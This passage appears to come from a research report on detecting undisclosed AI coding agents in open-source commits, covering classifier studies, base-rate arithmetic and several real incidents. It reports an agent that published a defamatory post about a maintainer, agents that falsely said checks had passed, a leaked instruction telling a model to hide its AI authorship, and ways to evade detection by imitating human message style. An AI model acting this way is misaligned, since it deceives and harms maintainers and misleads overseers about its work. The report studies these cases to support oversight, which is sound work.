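*AgenTag* also includes a test on unseen agents. Ghaleb trained the network on four of the five agents, then gave it pull requests from all five and measured how closely each one resembled the nearest known agent. The fifth agent's pull requests should show less resemblance. The average ROC AUC was 0.84, with Devin the easiest to recognize as new (0.91) and Claude Code the hardest (0.80).

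This test had no human pull requests either. A person's pull request would presumably also look unlike those of the four known agents, so the score of 0.84 doesn't show that the network can distinguish a new agent from a person. Ghaleb suggests that a platform could flag a pull request as "an agent, but not one we know", but the platform would first have to establish by other means that an agent wrote it.

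The network can also learn to recognize a new agent from ten labeled pull requests without being retrained, but not very well, with an F1 of 0.55 for that agent. This would be useful when a company releases a new product and anyone can collect examples. To recognize an agent that an organization has kept secret, an investigator would need ten pull requests known to be its work, and anyone who could supply those would already know about the agent.

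### Commits at the share agents actually had

In October, Horikawa and colleagues tested single commits, with agent and human commits in roughly the proportions found in real projects. They collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established projects. They used about five million of these, from before coding agents were common, to show how human commits have changed. The main test used 2,704,768 commits from June 2025 to August 2026, of which agents had signed 5.9%.

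Claude Code made 83% of the agent commits the researchers collected, although it supplied only 458 pull requests in Ghaleb's studies. This fits with Khosravani and Mockus's finding that it usually commits directly rather than through pull requests. Codex, the agent with the most pull requests, is missing from the data because its commits carry no mark that the researchers' rules could identify.

Horikawa and colleagues removed lines with credits, tool links and templates, and replaced any remaining tool names with a placeholder. They tested detectors only on projects absent from the training data. One detector, again XGBoost, used 32 features, such as the length of the message and the number of lines changed per file. Another learned which words in the message and code suggest an agent, using *TF-IDF*, which gives more weight to words that are frequent in one text and rare in others.

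The feature detector had a ROC AUC of 0.79 and the word detector 0.859. At the thresholds the researchers had chosen in advance, the detectors' precision was only 0.184 and 0.332, respectively. Among 1,000 commits, 59 of them by agents, the word detector would flag about 88, of which about 29 would be by agents and 59 by humans. It would miss the other 30 agent commits.

Flagging only the 1% of commits that the feature detector scored highest didn't solve the problem, because more than two thirds of them were labeled human. A more capable model, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, didn't solve it either. Given 16 labeled examples, it scored 0.80 on a sample of 4,000 commits, compared with 0.78 for the feature detector. A detector built on the neural network CodeBERT scored highest on that sample, at 0.85, but at the real share of agent commits, only 17% of the commits it flagged would be by agents.

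### How a high F1 can hide low precision

Horikawa's detectors may not be much worse than Ghaleb's, even though Horikawa's precision is 0.33 and Ghaleb's F1 is 0.89. Suppose a detector has a precision and recall of 0.89 on equal numbers of agent and human items, so it finds 89% of the agent items and wrongly flags 11% of the human ones. Among 1,000 commits with 59 from agents, the same detector would flag about 53 agent commits and 104 human ones. Its precision would fall to 0.34 because there are about sixteen times as many human commits as agent commits.

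Horikawa and colleagues obtained a weighted F1 of up to 0.78 on their own balanced sample. Ghaleb's detector scored 0.77 using only commit messages. The two studies classify different things, but their results are similar under similar conditions.

Weighted F1 is especially misleading when one class is rare. The word detector's weighted F1 on the full test set was 0.919, even though its precision was 0.332. People wrote 94% of the commits, so the detector's F1 for human commits, about 0.95, gets 94% of the weight. Its F1 for agent commits is only 0.40. A detector that labeled every commit human would have a weighted F1 of 0.91.

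### Commits of similar size

Horikawa and colleagues also tested the detectors on agent and human commits with messages of similar length. They paired each agent commit with a human commit from the same project, month and programming language, and in the same range for words in the message, lines changed and files changed.

For Claude Code, ROC AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.543 with the feature detector and from 0.86 to 0.600 with the word detector. When the word detector could read only the code, it scored 0.53, barely better than guessing. The length ranges were broad enough that a 12-word message could be paired with a 50-word one, so the detectors may still have been using differences in length.

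Copilot was easier to recognize, with scores of 0.69 and 0.74. It would have seemed much easier if the researchers had removed only the lines that name the product. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) says that Copilot is the author of its commits and the person who assigned the task is the co-author. A co-author line crediting a person therefore suggests that Copilot wrote the code. About 85% of sampled Copilot messages had a co-author line, compared with 6% of human ones. The word detector scored 0.91 on the matched pairs when these lines and the "Initial plan" lines were left in.

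An agent's habits make it hard to remove its signature completely, both for researchers and for an operator trying to hide the agent. But an operator who knows about these habits can change them. GitHub changed the format of Copilot commits in March 2026, when it added a link to the agent's session logs to each one.

### Agents missing from the training data

In the test most relevant to a hidden agent, Horikawa and colleagues removed one agent and every project where it appeared from the training data, then tested whether the detector could distinguish that agent's commits from human ones. The table shows the feature detector's results.

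| Agent | Agent commits collected | ROC AUC, agent in training data | ROC AUC, agent unseen | Precision, agent unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 141,034 | 0.786 | 0.702 | 0.069 |
| Copilot | 27,179 | 0.824 | 0.706 | 0.047 |
| Cursor | 1,160 | 0.879 | 0.898 | 0.069 |
| Google Jules | 313 | 0.853 | 0.921 | 0.021 |
| Devin | 75 | 0.904 | 0.893 | 0.016 |

The two ROC AUC columns use different sets of human commits, so the small rises for Cursor and Jules do not mean that a detector works better on agents it has never seen. The three smaller agents have few commits, from a handful of projects. Their high scores may also depend on Claude Code, which was in the training data each time. A typical Claude Code message has 65 words, Devin's has 60 and Jules's 56, compared with 9 for a person's, so a detector that has learned to flag long messages will also flag other agents that write them.

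The word detector was the better of the two on known agents but did worse on unseen ones, scoring 0.524 for Claude Code and 0.63 for Copilot. It had mostly learned the vocabulary of particular products.

The feature detector's 0.70 is still well above chance, but using it requires a threshold, which can only be chosen using known agents. At the preset threshold, the detector found 0.5% of Claude Code's commits, or about 700 of 141,034. Its precision was 0.069, and Claude Code had written 6.0% of the test commits, so flagging commits at random would have been almost as precise.

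With a threshold of 0.5 instead, recall was 12%, but nobody could have known this threshold was better without labeled commits from Claude Code.

The small number of remaining training examples doesn't seem to explain these results. Removing Claude Code's projects left only 6,527 agent commits for training, but when the researchers cut the training data for the other agents to the same size, those agents' scores hardly changed. Training on other agents' commits from the projects in the test helped somewhat, raising the detector's ROC AUC for Claude Code to 0.77. An investigator examining one company could do the same if known agents had also worked on its projects.

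### Drift between July 2025 and August 2026

A detector can also lose accuracy on agents it was trained on. Horikawa and colleagues trained the feature detector on commits from June 2025 and tested it, unchanged, on commits from each of the next 14 months. For Copilot, ROC AUC fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 in August.

The researchers suspect a change in how Copilot's work reached the projects. When someone squashes a pull request into a single commit, the resulting message often lists the titles of the original commits, including "Initial plan". The share of Copilot messages containing "Initial plan" fell from 26% in February 2026 to 9% in April and later recovered, and the share containing lists of commit titles followed the same pattern. Both make messages longer and give them a recognizable layout, so a detector could rely on them even after the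 product's name was removed.

Claude Code's ROC AUC was steadier, between 0.67 and 0.78, but at the threshold chosen in June 2025, the classifier never found more than 9% of its commits in any later month. Precision rose from 0.03 to 0.32, mainly because Claude Code's share of the commits rose from 0.3% to 10.8%.

Adding newer training data improved detection of Claude Code. On commits from August 2026, the word detector scored 0.63 when its training data ended in June 2025 and 0.80 when the data ran through July 2026. Detection of Copilot did not clearly improve. Ghaleb also found that detectors trained on earlier pull requests did somewhat worse on later ones, especially for less common agents.

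If someone uses such a detector to follow one organization over time, a fall in flagged commits might mean that the organization has stopped using agents, or only that it has changed how it merges pull requests.

### Descriptions matter more than code

All three studies found that agents differ most clearly in how they describe their changes. In the typical project in Horikawa and colleagues' data, Claude Code's messages had a median of 73 words and people's had a median of 10. Removing the message features lowered the feature detector's ROC AUC from 0.79 to 0.65, while removing any other group of features barely changed it. A much simpler detector that used only the number of words in the message, lines changed and files changed also scored 0.79.

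The code alone gave at most 0.716, and some of that probably came from its length. Robbes and colleagues found that the median AI-assisted commit adds 31 lines, while the median human commit adds 11. Ghaleb tried four ways of representing the code to identify the agent, and none improved noticeably on the text. Code style had usually been the best clue in earlier research on identifying human programmers.

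One likely explanation is that a project's existing code limits how a new change can look, while commit messages are much freer. In a small example of this, *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) compared log messages, the text that a program records as it runs, and found that agents and people wrote them at similar lengths in 49 of 77 projects.

Some agents write briefly. After Ghaleb removed the credit lines, the median commit message was 231 characters for Claude Code and 35 for Codex. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of fixes for slow software, found a median of 39 words in Codex's pull-request descriptions and 393 in Copilot's. Horikawa and colleagues had to leave out Codex, so their results provide little evidence about agents that write briefly. A hidden agent that writes as briefly as Codex could be harder to find than Claude Code was.

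Message length is also easy to change. In January, Ghaleb thought that evading detection would require sophisticated knowledge of which features matter, but by August acknowledged that an operator could simply tell the agent in a project file to write in a plain, human style. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* describes instruction files in which some users already forbid the agent to sign commits under any circumstances.

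None of the three studies tested an agent told to write short messages. Claude Code became hard to distinguish from people among commits of similar size, which suggests that such an agent might be too. This is only a rough guide, because an agent told to write ten words might choose different words from those in its naturally short messages.

People's messages are becoming more like those of agents. In Horikawa and colleagues' data, the median human message grew from 7 words in 2020–21 to 8 in 2023–24 and 9 in 2025–26. When they used human commits from 2023–24 for comparison, the feature detector scored 0.84 instead of 0.79. Only old human commits are sure to be free of agent work, but a test that uses them will make detection look easier than it now is.

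Some of these longer messages may come from AI even when the code does not. In October 2025, GitHub made Copilot's commit message suggestions available to all Copilot users who edit files on its website (GitHub, 2025). A person can fix a line by hand and accept an AI-written message for the commit. A detector that relies mainly on the message could easily flag that commit.

### Errors in the human and agent labels

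Some of the "human" labels in these studies are wrong. Ghaleb found explicit agent marks in 334 (5%) of the 6,618 pull requests labelled human in AIDev. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, removed 1,044 (16%) of the same 6,618 after checking account names and descriptions by hand. Their count includes ordinary bots as well as AI agents, so it doesn't contradict Ghaleb's.

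*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) produced cleaner labels by searching pull requests for explicit marks and statements of AI use. It then checked 150 of them by hand and found that the search had missed AI involvement in three. With so few errors, the true error rate could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 6%. The check suggests that the search worked well, but it could find only AI use that had left some evidence, so the remaining pull requests may not all be free of AI.

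Codex is probably a larger source of error. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett report in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) that Codex's commits appear under the developer's account and that fewer than 2% carry any mark. Horikawa and colleagues chose their projects from AIDev, where Codex is the most common agent, so Codex likely wrote some of the commits they counted as human.

Such errors could greatly change the measured precision. In the main test, the word detector flagged about 240,000 commits, of which some 80,000 had an agent's signature. Suppose agents had also written 5% of the 2.5 million commits labeled human, and the detector found half of them, as it did with the signed ones. About 63,000 of its apparent mistakes would then be correct, and its precision would be 0.60 instead of 0.33. The 5% is an assumption, and brief messages like Codex's would be harder to find, so the real correction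 may be much smaller. Horikawa and colleagues say they don't know whether label errors make their detectors look better or worse, and they plan to inspect the highest-scoring commits labeled human.

Ghaleb removed explicit AI marks from supposedly human pull requests before running a detector on the text. The detector rated 87 of these pull requests more than 90% likely to be an agent's. Of those 87, 39% had originally carried AI marks, compared with 5% overall, so the detector was evidently finding real agent work. Of the 40 with the highest scores, 14 disclosed AI use. Most of the others had the headings and commit style typical of agents, but there was no way to confirm who had written them.

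Agent labels can be wrong too. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, excluding Codex's, only 54% of merged agent pull requests consisted entirely of commits attributed to agents. If a maintainer squashes one of the others, a person's work may end up in a single commit under the agent's name. In 2026, Visual Studio Code also added co-author lines crediting Copilot to human commits. Horikawa and colleagues avoided these false labels because they identified Copilot by its author account.

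### Masked signatures and undisclosed work

Even with correct labels, these tests would have a more basic limit, because their agent commits originally had signatures, which the researchers removed. Horikawa and colleagues caution that detecting such commits is not the same as detecting undisclosed agent use. Someone who leaves the default credit line in place has probably kept the default message style too, while someone who switches it off may also rewrite the message, edit the code, or have the agent follow a project's house style.

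The difference could also go the other way. Few of the slop pull requests that Raskin and colleagues studied disclosed AI use at first, but many looked like AI work to the maintainers. Some people who don't disclose AI use evidently make little effort to disguise it, though the maintainers may have missed the work of more careful users.

The closest available test uses 334 marked pull requests that Ghaleb found in a dataset that had labeled them human based on the submitter's account. Without using the marks, the detector rated 693 pull requests labeled human as more likely than not to be an agent's, and about 130 of these (18.8%) were among the 334. It therefore missed about 60% of the pull requests in which AI use was certain. The human labels on these pull requests in the training data probably lowered their scores, and the AI may have done only a small part of the work in some of them.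 The pull requests were also not truly hidden, since anyone who read them could have seen the marks.

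## Cases in which a hidden or anonymous agent came to light

In those tests, researchers created the "hidden" agent work by deleting signatures. In early 2026, several real cases became public in which either someone had concealed an AI's part in a contribution or an agent had worked openly while its operator stayed anonymous. People learned of them through a packaging mistake, a public quarrel, an email and a note in a project's instructions.

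### The "undercover" setting in Claude Code

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic released an update to Claude Code that included a file meant only for debugging. The file pointed to a full copy of the program's source code, about 512,000 lines. Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, announced this on March 31, and within hours developers had copied the code and started reading it. Among other things, they found a setting called "undercover mode".

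When an Anthropic employee used Claude Code in a public repository, a setting in the program added a passage to the model's instructions. AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026) reproduces it. The passage bans Anthropic's internal information, including model code names, unreleased version numbers and internal project names, from commit messages and pull requests. It also bans co-author lines, the phrase "Claude Code" and any mention that the writer is an AI. The setting stays on unless the program can confirm that it is working in an internal repository, and employees cannot turn it off.

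Claude Code checks for a user type reserved for Anthropic's staff before it does this, and Tenki, a company that sells a code-review tool, reports that the version customers install leaves the function out. Nobody could have found the setting by examining a program that omits it, so it took a leak to reveal it. Some accounts of the leak nevertheless give the impression that every copy of Claude Code did this. Customers can choose to switch off the credit line in their own settings.

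The setting hid the AI authorship of particular contributions, but the agent was publicly known, so this was not a case of an undeclared agent program. Anthropic sells Claude Code to the public, and Boris Cherny, who created it, has said that it wrote all of his recent contributions to Claude Code's own code.

It is unclear how long the setting had been in use. The leaked passage gives "opus-4-7" as an example of an unreleased version, and Anthropic's most powerful public model at the time was Opus 4.6. Somebody had therefore probably written or updated the text shortly before the leak, but the setting itself could be older. An early version of Claude Code had leaked in February 2025, and comparing the two copies might narrow down the period.

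Alex Kim, an independent developer, published one of the first analyses, *The Claude Code Source Leak* (2026). He accepted that a company may hide its code names, but wrote, "Having the AI actively pretend to be human is a different thing" (quoted in Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*). Other critics pointed to a line that tells the model to write commit messages as a human developer would. Kilo, a competing vendor, reports in its blog post *Claude Code Source Leak* (2026) that a writer for one engineering blog asked what else a tool might conceal if it would conceal its own identity.

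The setting may instead have been meant to protect trade secrets. According to a comment in the code, quoted by Tenki, its purpose was to guard against leaks of model code names. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that the setting may have let Anthropic test unannounced models, or work with unannounced partners, without revealing them.

This reading explains more of the passage than its critics allow. Claude Code's usual credit line names the model as well as the product, so an employee who tested an unreleased model with that line in place could have revealed the model publicly. One of the forbidden examples that a Hacker News commenter copied from the code is a co-author line for Claude Opus 4.6. However, a line that said only "Claude" would also have kept the model secret, and admitting that an AI wrote a message doesn't reveal a code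 name. The setting was probably meant to keep models secret, but it hid more than that required, and its purpose makes no difference to a maintainer who received one of these contributions.

Anthropic has confirmed the leak, calling it "a release packaging issue caused by human error ..." in a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*. The company also denied that anyone had bypassed its normal release safeguards, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*. Neither comment mentions the undercover mode setting, and Anthropic did not answer Scientific American's request for comment.

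The code shows what the model was told to do in public repositories, but not how often employees used it there. Kilo and Scientific American describe the setting but don't identify any commit written under it, and it is unclear whether anyone has traced such commits since. This would be difficult for an outside investigator, who could collect the public commits of known Anthropic employees but would find hand-written commits among those without a credit line. The detectors that Horikawa and colleagues tested would help little in separating these from the model's commits. Anthropic could presumably do much better with its own usage records.

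### MJ Rathbun, an agent without a known operator

In a February 2026 dispute over a small code change, everyone could see that an agent was involved, but nobody knew whose it was. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* is a first-hand account by Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The project accepts new code only if a human takes part and can show that they understand the change.

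An account called crabby-rathbun, which used the name MJ Rathbun, sent matplotlib a pull request with a minor performance improvement. Willison (2026) notes that the pull request was clearly AI-generated and answered an issue labeled as a good first task for newcomers. The account's profile also had a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, which hinted at OpenClaw, free software for running an agent on one's own computer. Users give the agent a personality in a text file and can then leave it to work with hardly any supervision.

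Shambaugh closed the pull request. A post of about 1,100 words then appeared on the agent's blog. It named him, accused him of prejudice against AI, speculated that he felt threatened, and included invented details. Shambaugh replied in his own post that it is impossible in practice to find out whose computer such an agent runs on. OpenClaw requires no registration, and Moltbook, a social network for these agents, requires only an unverified X account.

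Shambaugh appealed to the agent's operator to come forward, anonymously if they preferred. In a later post, he asked anyone who claimed to be the operator to prove it by publishing an agreed key from one of the agent's accounts. He also collected the record of the agent's GitHub activity, using instructions from a reader, Robert Lehmann. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The attack on Shambaugh appeared eight hours into that stretch.

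This is good evidence that software was running the account, since one person could hardly have kept up that rhythm. It doesn't show whether the operator ordered the attack, because the operator could have sent an instruction at any point in the 59 hours. It also didn't help locate the operator. Shambaugh tried sorting the activity by time of day, but much of it was replies to other people, and he thinks the pattern mostly reflects when Americans were awake.

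The agent's statements were of little use either. A comment from its account said that the operator had told it, after the dispute, to stop wasting effort on arguments with maintainers, and that the agent had deployed itself. Shambaugh gave the comment little weight.

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack, in mid-February according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. By this account, its task was to find bugs in science projects, fix them and open pull requests, and the operator mostly sent it messages of five to ten words. When it reported comments on its work, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. The agent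 had also used models from several companies, so an investigator could not have attributed the account to a single model.

The operator's statement appeared on the agent's own blog, so its author very likely controlled the agent. Shambaugh stresses that nobody can verify the rest of the story. He estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. Shambaugh was the target of the attack, but he gives his evidence for each estimate. For example, the operator's statement has spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts have straight apostrophes, so the two probably came from different writers.

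Shambaugh cites a study from Tsinghua University that gives some reason for the 5%. It attributed an estimated 54% of activity on Moltbook to humans posing as bots, so an account presented as an agent's may be run by a person. This is seldom a problem for researchers who rely on declared agents, because few people would gain anything by passing off their own bug fix as a machine's. Such impersonation is more likely when an agent's behavior attracts a large audience.

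The operator was completely unknown for about a week and partly unknown after that. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but didn't publish them because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. The account then became inactive. GitHub presumably has login records that would reveal more about the operator than the public pages do, but maintainers can't access them.

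### Kai Gritun's offer of help

Another agent revealed itself that month in an email to Nolan Lawson, a developer at the security company Socket. The email was about PouchDB, a database for JavaScript programs, which Lawson maintains. According to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026), the sender, called Kai Gritun, introduced itself as "an autonomous AI agent", said that OpenClaw had merged at least six of its pull requests, and asked to contribute to other important projects.

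Socket reported that the account had sent pull requests to many projects. The company was less worried about the quality of the code than about how a record of accepted work could be used. An agent can submit huge numbers of contributions, and an account with enough merges begins to look trustworthy. Someone could later use that trust to attack software that many others depend on. Socket described this as a risk, and the email is not evidence that Kai Gritun's operator planned it.

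It is unclear how much was hidden in this case. The six merges came before the email, so the account had already been contributing for some time. But OpenClaw is a project for building agents, and its maintainers may have known they were dealing with an agent, or not cared. Lawson learned from the email that an AI was involved. The introduction did not include the name of a person or company.

The email reads like a job application, and an operator who wanted publicity or paid work for an agent would gain from announcing it. An organization that had hidden its agent from a regulator would have no such incentive, so cases like this one give little idea of how it would behave.

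### A request in a contribution guide

A maintainer can ask whether an agent is involved instead of waiting for an announcement. Glama's *Open Source Has a Bot Problem* (2026) describes a case in which one did. Its writer, who uses the name punkpeye, maintains awesome-mcp-servers, a popular list of programs that connect AI models to outside tools and data. People send pull requests to add their own programs to the list, and in a year he had reviewed and closed more than 2,000 by hand.

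Early in 2026 the number rose from a handful a day to 20, 50 or more. The descriptions seemed to follow a template and lacked the enthusiasm of developers showing their work publicly for the first time. He suspected agents but had no practical way to tell them from people one at a time. Someone in a chat group suggested, as a joke, that he slip an instruction to the agents into text they would read.

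He added a note to the project's contribution guide, the file that tells newcomers how to submit a change. In the note, he invited automated agents to end their pull request titles with three robot emoji and promised that marked pull requests would be merged faster. In the first 24 hours, 21 of 40 new pull requests carried the emoji. He estimated that another eight came from bots that had not followed the instruction, which would bring the total to 29 of 40, or 73%.

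If that estimate is right, the note exposed 21 of 29 agent pull requests, a recall of 72%. That is well above what the detectors in the previous section achieved on unfamiliar agents, and it required no training data. But the estimate of eight comes from the same impressions of style that had earlier been too slow and uncertain to rely on. The precision is also unknown. A person who read the guide and wanted a quick merge could have added the emoji too, and a developer who had an assistant prepare the pull request might have checked the work and left them in.

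The figures come from one day at one unusual project. A place on a popular list is free advertising, so developers have good reason to send an agent to apply for it. The maintainer says he sees the same problem, to a lesser degree, in every open-source project he contributes to.

Some of the agents behind the marked pull requests answered review comments and followed complicated directions, so a maintainer who took responsiveness as a sign of a human would have made mistakes. The list requires each program to pass checks on Glama's website, which involves opening an account and configuring a test environment, and at least one agent completed all of those steps. Other agents reported that checks had passed when they had not.

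The AI authorship of these pull requests had stayed hidden for a few months at most, since the rise in volume began only that year. The emoji did not show which product had written a pull request or who was running it. The maintainer then asked how people had set up their agents, and several replied. Some of the operators apparently had no particular wish to hide and had sent an agent to do a chore without thinking about whether to mention it.

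A request of this kind may not work for long. The maintainer promised faster merging to get agents to add the emoji, but he gave priority to the pull requests without them. Operators who read his post would have learned that marking their work lowered its priority. Curl's disclosure form had failed in much the same way.

The trial could still help researchers test detectors, though its author did not mention this use. A request in a contribution guide could produce labeled examples of agent work that carried no signature before, which these tests have lacked. Researchers would have to check for other marks and ask the submitters how much of the work they did themselves. Twenty-one examples would be too few, but a few dozen cooperative projects could supply many more.

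### The xz backdoor

Before these agents existed, a human contributor with a false identity gained a project's trust by building a good record. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes to xz, a data-compression tool that is part of most Linux systems. The project's one overworked maintainer gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, including the right to publish releases. In February 2024 a release under Jia Tan's control contained a *backdoor*, hidden code that could give an attacker access to affected machines.

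Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, found the backdoor while measuring something else, when he noticed that remote logins on a test machine were using too much processor time. In his published timings, a login took about 0.8 seconds with the new version of xz and 0.3 seconds without it. He traced the delay to the compression library and announced the backdoor on March 29, 2024. The persona had lasted more than two years, but the malicious release had been out for only about five weeks, and most of the systems that had received it were test versions.

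Someone outside the project exposed Jia Tan's code after noticing how the finished program behaved. Reading the project's history had not exposed Jia Tan, whose earlier contributions were mostly real improvements. The discovery ended the account's usefulness but did not reveal who was behind the name.

This case is only partly comparable to that of a hidden agent. A backdoor has to do something that the legitimate program doesn't, and here the extra work took half a second. If Jia Tan had kept sending good patches and never added the backdoor, Freund would have had no delay to measure, and the false name might still be in use today. Ordinary, competent code from an agent has no such side effect, so an organization that used an undeclared agent to write normal software would not be exposed in this way.

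### What each route revealed

The facts that became known in each case depended on how it came to light. The leak of Claude Code's source revealed the exact wording of a company's instruction but no list of commits. The note in the contribution guide identified individual pull requests but not who had sent them. Only the people or agents themselves disclosed anything about an operator, and MJ Rathbun's operator chose what to disclose and withheld their name.

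A high volume of submissions is weaker evidence of an undeclared agent. It made the maintainers of awesome-mcp-servers and DataFusion suspicious, but the awesome-mcp-servers maintainer needed the emoji to tell agents' submissions from the others. Shambaugh's 59-hour record was stronger evidence because it showed that the activity was continuous as well as heavy, but he collected it only after the attack gave him a reason to look at that account. Thousands of other accounts may have had similar records that nobody examined.

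Some of these routes would be less likely to expose an agent that an organization was hiding from a regulator. Anthropic's mistake could expose the setting because the company ships Claude Code to the public. A company that kept its agent on its own machines could not release the code by accident in this way, though an employee could still disclose it or an intruder could steal it. An operator is unlikely to disclose an agent voluntarily when doing so could bring a penalty. A quarrel like MJ Rathbun's is possible wherever an agent deals with strangers, but a company would probably supervise its agent more closely than a hobbyist who told it not to ask.

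These cases also don't show how often hidden agents come to light, because agents that stay hidden leave no case to study. If 100 organizations each ran one and five were discovered, the public would know of five cases but not whether they were five of 100 or five of six. The five would also be the careless or talkative organizations, or those whose agents offended somebody, so the known cases may make hidden agents look clumsier than they are.

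The short durations are also misleading because the software was new. By Shambaugh's account, OpenClaw had been out for about two weeks when he wrote his first post, so no agent built on it could have been hidden for two years. Any agent that started work in early 2026 and stays hidden until 2028 will be missing from every list compiled before then. Jia Tan's two years may be a better guide to how long a patient operator could last, but that is also a single case, and it ended because an engineer investigated a half-second delay.

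## What detection errors imply when the agent sought is rare

The known cases came to light by accident or because somebody talked. An investigator could instead look for a hidden agent by running a detector over public commits. But such an agent would probably write a tiny fraction of all commits, so even a small false positive rate would produce far more false leads than true ones.

No study has worked through this case, so the calculation below is new. The error rates come from the word detector of Horikawa and colleagues, the best they tried on their full set of commits after removing signatures. The assumed share of public commits written by an undeclared agent program is one in 100,000.

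### One commit in 100,000

Agents wrote 5.9% of the commits in that test, and the detector had a recall of 0.497 and a precision of 0.332. Its *false-positive rate*, the share of human commits that it wrongly flags, can be calculated from these figures. Among 100,000 commits, agents wrote 5,900, and the detector correctly flags about 2,930 of them. Those are 33.2% of its flags, so it flags about 8,830 commits in all, including about 5,900 written by people. People wrote 94,100 commits, so the false-positive rate is about 6.3%.

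| Author | Commits | Flagged commits |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94,100 | about 5,900 |
| Ordinary agents | 5,899 | about 2,900 |
| The undeclared program | 1 | 0.5 on average |
| Total | 100,000 | about 8,800 |

It is a coincidence that the detector flags as many human commits as agents wrote in total.

Only about one flagged commit in 18,000 would come from the program. That is nearly six times better than picking commits at random, but an investigator would still have to check 8,800 flagged commits for an even chance of finding one from the program. A stricter threshold would shorten the list without raising the share of commits that come from the program. When Horikawa and colleagues selected only the 1% of commits that their feature detector scored highest, they found 5.3% of the agent commits. Of 1,000 commits selected this way, an average of 0.05 would come from the program, or about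 one in 19,000.

At GitHub's April 2026 rate of 275 million commits a week, quoted by Willison, a program responsible for one commit in 100,000 would write 2,750 a week, which is not especially small. The detector would flag about 24 million commits a week. If a reviewer needed one minute for each, checking them would take about 10,000 people working full time. These figures are rough because GitHub's mix of commits surely differs from that of the established projects in the test, but no plausible correction would make the number of flagged commits manageable.

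Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about software that watches computers for break-ins. Because real intrusions are rare, the rate of false alarms limits these systems more than the share of intrusions they catch. For half of its flags to be correct while it still finds half of the agent program's commits, the commit detector can wrongly flag only one in 200,000 other commits. Its measured false-alarm rate on human commits is more than 12,000 times as high.

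A better agent detector would help only up to a point. A perfect one would flag no human commits and all 5,900 agent commits, but only one of those would be the program's. The rest would be correctly flagged commits from Claude Code, Copilot and similar products.

### Adding up the commits of one account

An investigator could look at accounts instead of single commits, since an account with many flags is more suspicious than an account with one. The usual way to combine such evidence is in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A flag multiplies the odds that an agent wrote a commit by

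recall ÷ false-positive rate = 0.497 ÷ 0.063 ≈ 7.9.

If flags on different commits were independent, their effects would multiply. Suppose an investigator initially gives an account a 1 in 100,000 chance of belonging to an agent. Six flags would multiply the odds by nearly 250,000, to about 2.5 to 1 that the account belongs to an agent.

Each unflagged commit also changes the odds that an account belongs to an agent, multiplying them by about 0.54, because the detector leaves 50.3% of agent commits and 93.7% of human commits unflagged. An agent's account would typically need about 16 commits, eight of them flagged, to reach even odds. Many active accounts make that many commits in a week.

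For human programmers, pooling code fragments by the same person can make attribution much more accurate. In *Git Blame Who?*, Dauber, Caliskan and colleagues (2017) tried to match fragments of C++ code from GitHub, averaging about five lines, to one of 106 known programmers by style. They identified the right programmer about 70% of the time from a single fragment, 95% from two fragments by the same person, and 99% from 15. A hastily trained classifier that was right only 38% of the time on single fragments reached 99% with 50.

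Pooling worked there because the mistakes were spread across different names. One fragment by Alice might be attributed to Bob and the next to Carol, so no wrong name collected much support, while Alice's own name kept coming up. Dauber and colleagues checked that the errors were roughly uncorrelated between fragments. A test for agents can be wrong about a person only by calling them an agent, so all its mistakes about that person support the same wrong answer.

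The detectors are also likely to make repeated mistakes about the same people. Those in Horikawa's study relied mostly on the length of the commit message, and people who write long messages tend to do so every time. If a detector flagged every commit by the 3% of people who write the longest messages, and about 3.4% of the commits by everyone else, its overall false-positive rate would still be 6.3%. If flags were independent, the chance of a person having six commits in a row flagged would be about one in 16 million. In this example, it would happen to about 2,800 of 94,100 people.

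Medical researchers face this problem when they study patients from the same clinic, who tend to resemble each other. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives the usual adjustment for it. Applied to an account, it means that n commits are worth only

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones, where r is the correlation between flags on two commits from the same account. With r = 0 every commit adds new evidence. With r = 1 the first commit has already provided all the evidence there is.

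| Correlation r | 6 commits count as | 50 commits count as | 1,000 commits count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 5.7 | 34 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An account's commits never count for more than 1 ÷ r independent commits, however many there are. In the example with the 3% of wordy people, r is about 0.46, so a thousand commits count for about two independent ones. The formula describes how precisely one can measure an average, so it is only a guide to how far the odds should move.

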